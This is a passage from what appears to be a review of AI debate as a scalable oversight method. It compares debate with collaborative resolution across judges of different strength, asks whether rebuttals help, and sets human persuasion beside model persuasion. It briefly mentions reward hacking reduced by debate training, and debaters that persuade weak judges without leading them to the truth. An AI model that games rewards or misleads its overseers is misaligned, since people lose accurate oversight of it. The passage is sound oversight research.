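
The judge's strength also matters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together instead of debating. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this format than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper suggests that weak judges find it hard to choose between two sophisticated arguments but can follow an agreement reached step by step.

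Rebuttals would show most directly whether the debaters followed each other's arguments, but they often help judges little. The judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* hardly needed them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate to train models on mathematics, found that an extra reply from the first debater helped a deliberately weakened judge but not the standard one.

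A debater that reliably leads judges to the truth, rather than just persuading them, must know something about the subject. But if judges are nearly as accurate without the rebuttals, their accuracy is weak evidence that the debaters followed the exchange.

### What people can do

People also persuade others about things they barely understand. Salespeople sell cars without knowing how engines work. In Liu and colleagues' study, ordinary participants persuaded quiz takers to choose the wrong answer about a third of the time. So a model that argues well for a policy it understands poorly isn't doing anything unusual.

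Understanding a subject is different from understanding a conversation. A salesperson who knows nothing about batteries will still notice when a customer says he has nowhere to charge a car. A salesperson who missed such remarks would sell fewer cars. The human comparison therefore supports the claim that persuasion doesn't require much knowledge of the subject, but it gives less support to the claim that a debater can persuade without following what the other person said.

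People can also follow debates that they couldn't argue well themselves. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) had people and fairly weak models judge debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. Reading the debates made people more accurate, even though few of them could have argued either side against an expert. The models' results ranged from significant improvement to decline.

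People can often judge arguments better than they can produce them. De Wynter and Yuan's claim would be more striking if a single model argued well in a conversation but judged that same conversation poorly. After ten turns against Ben, a human debater could nearly always list his objections and say which ones she had answered. Researchers could ask a debater model to do the same right after the debate, before asking it for a score.
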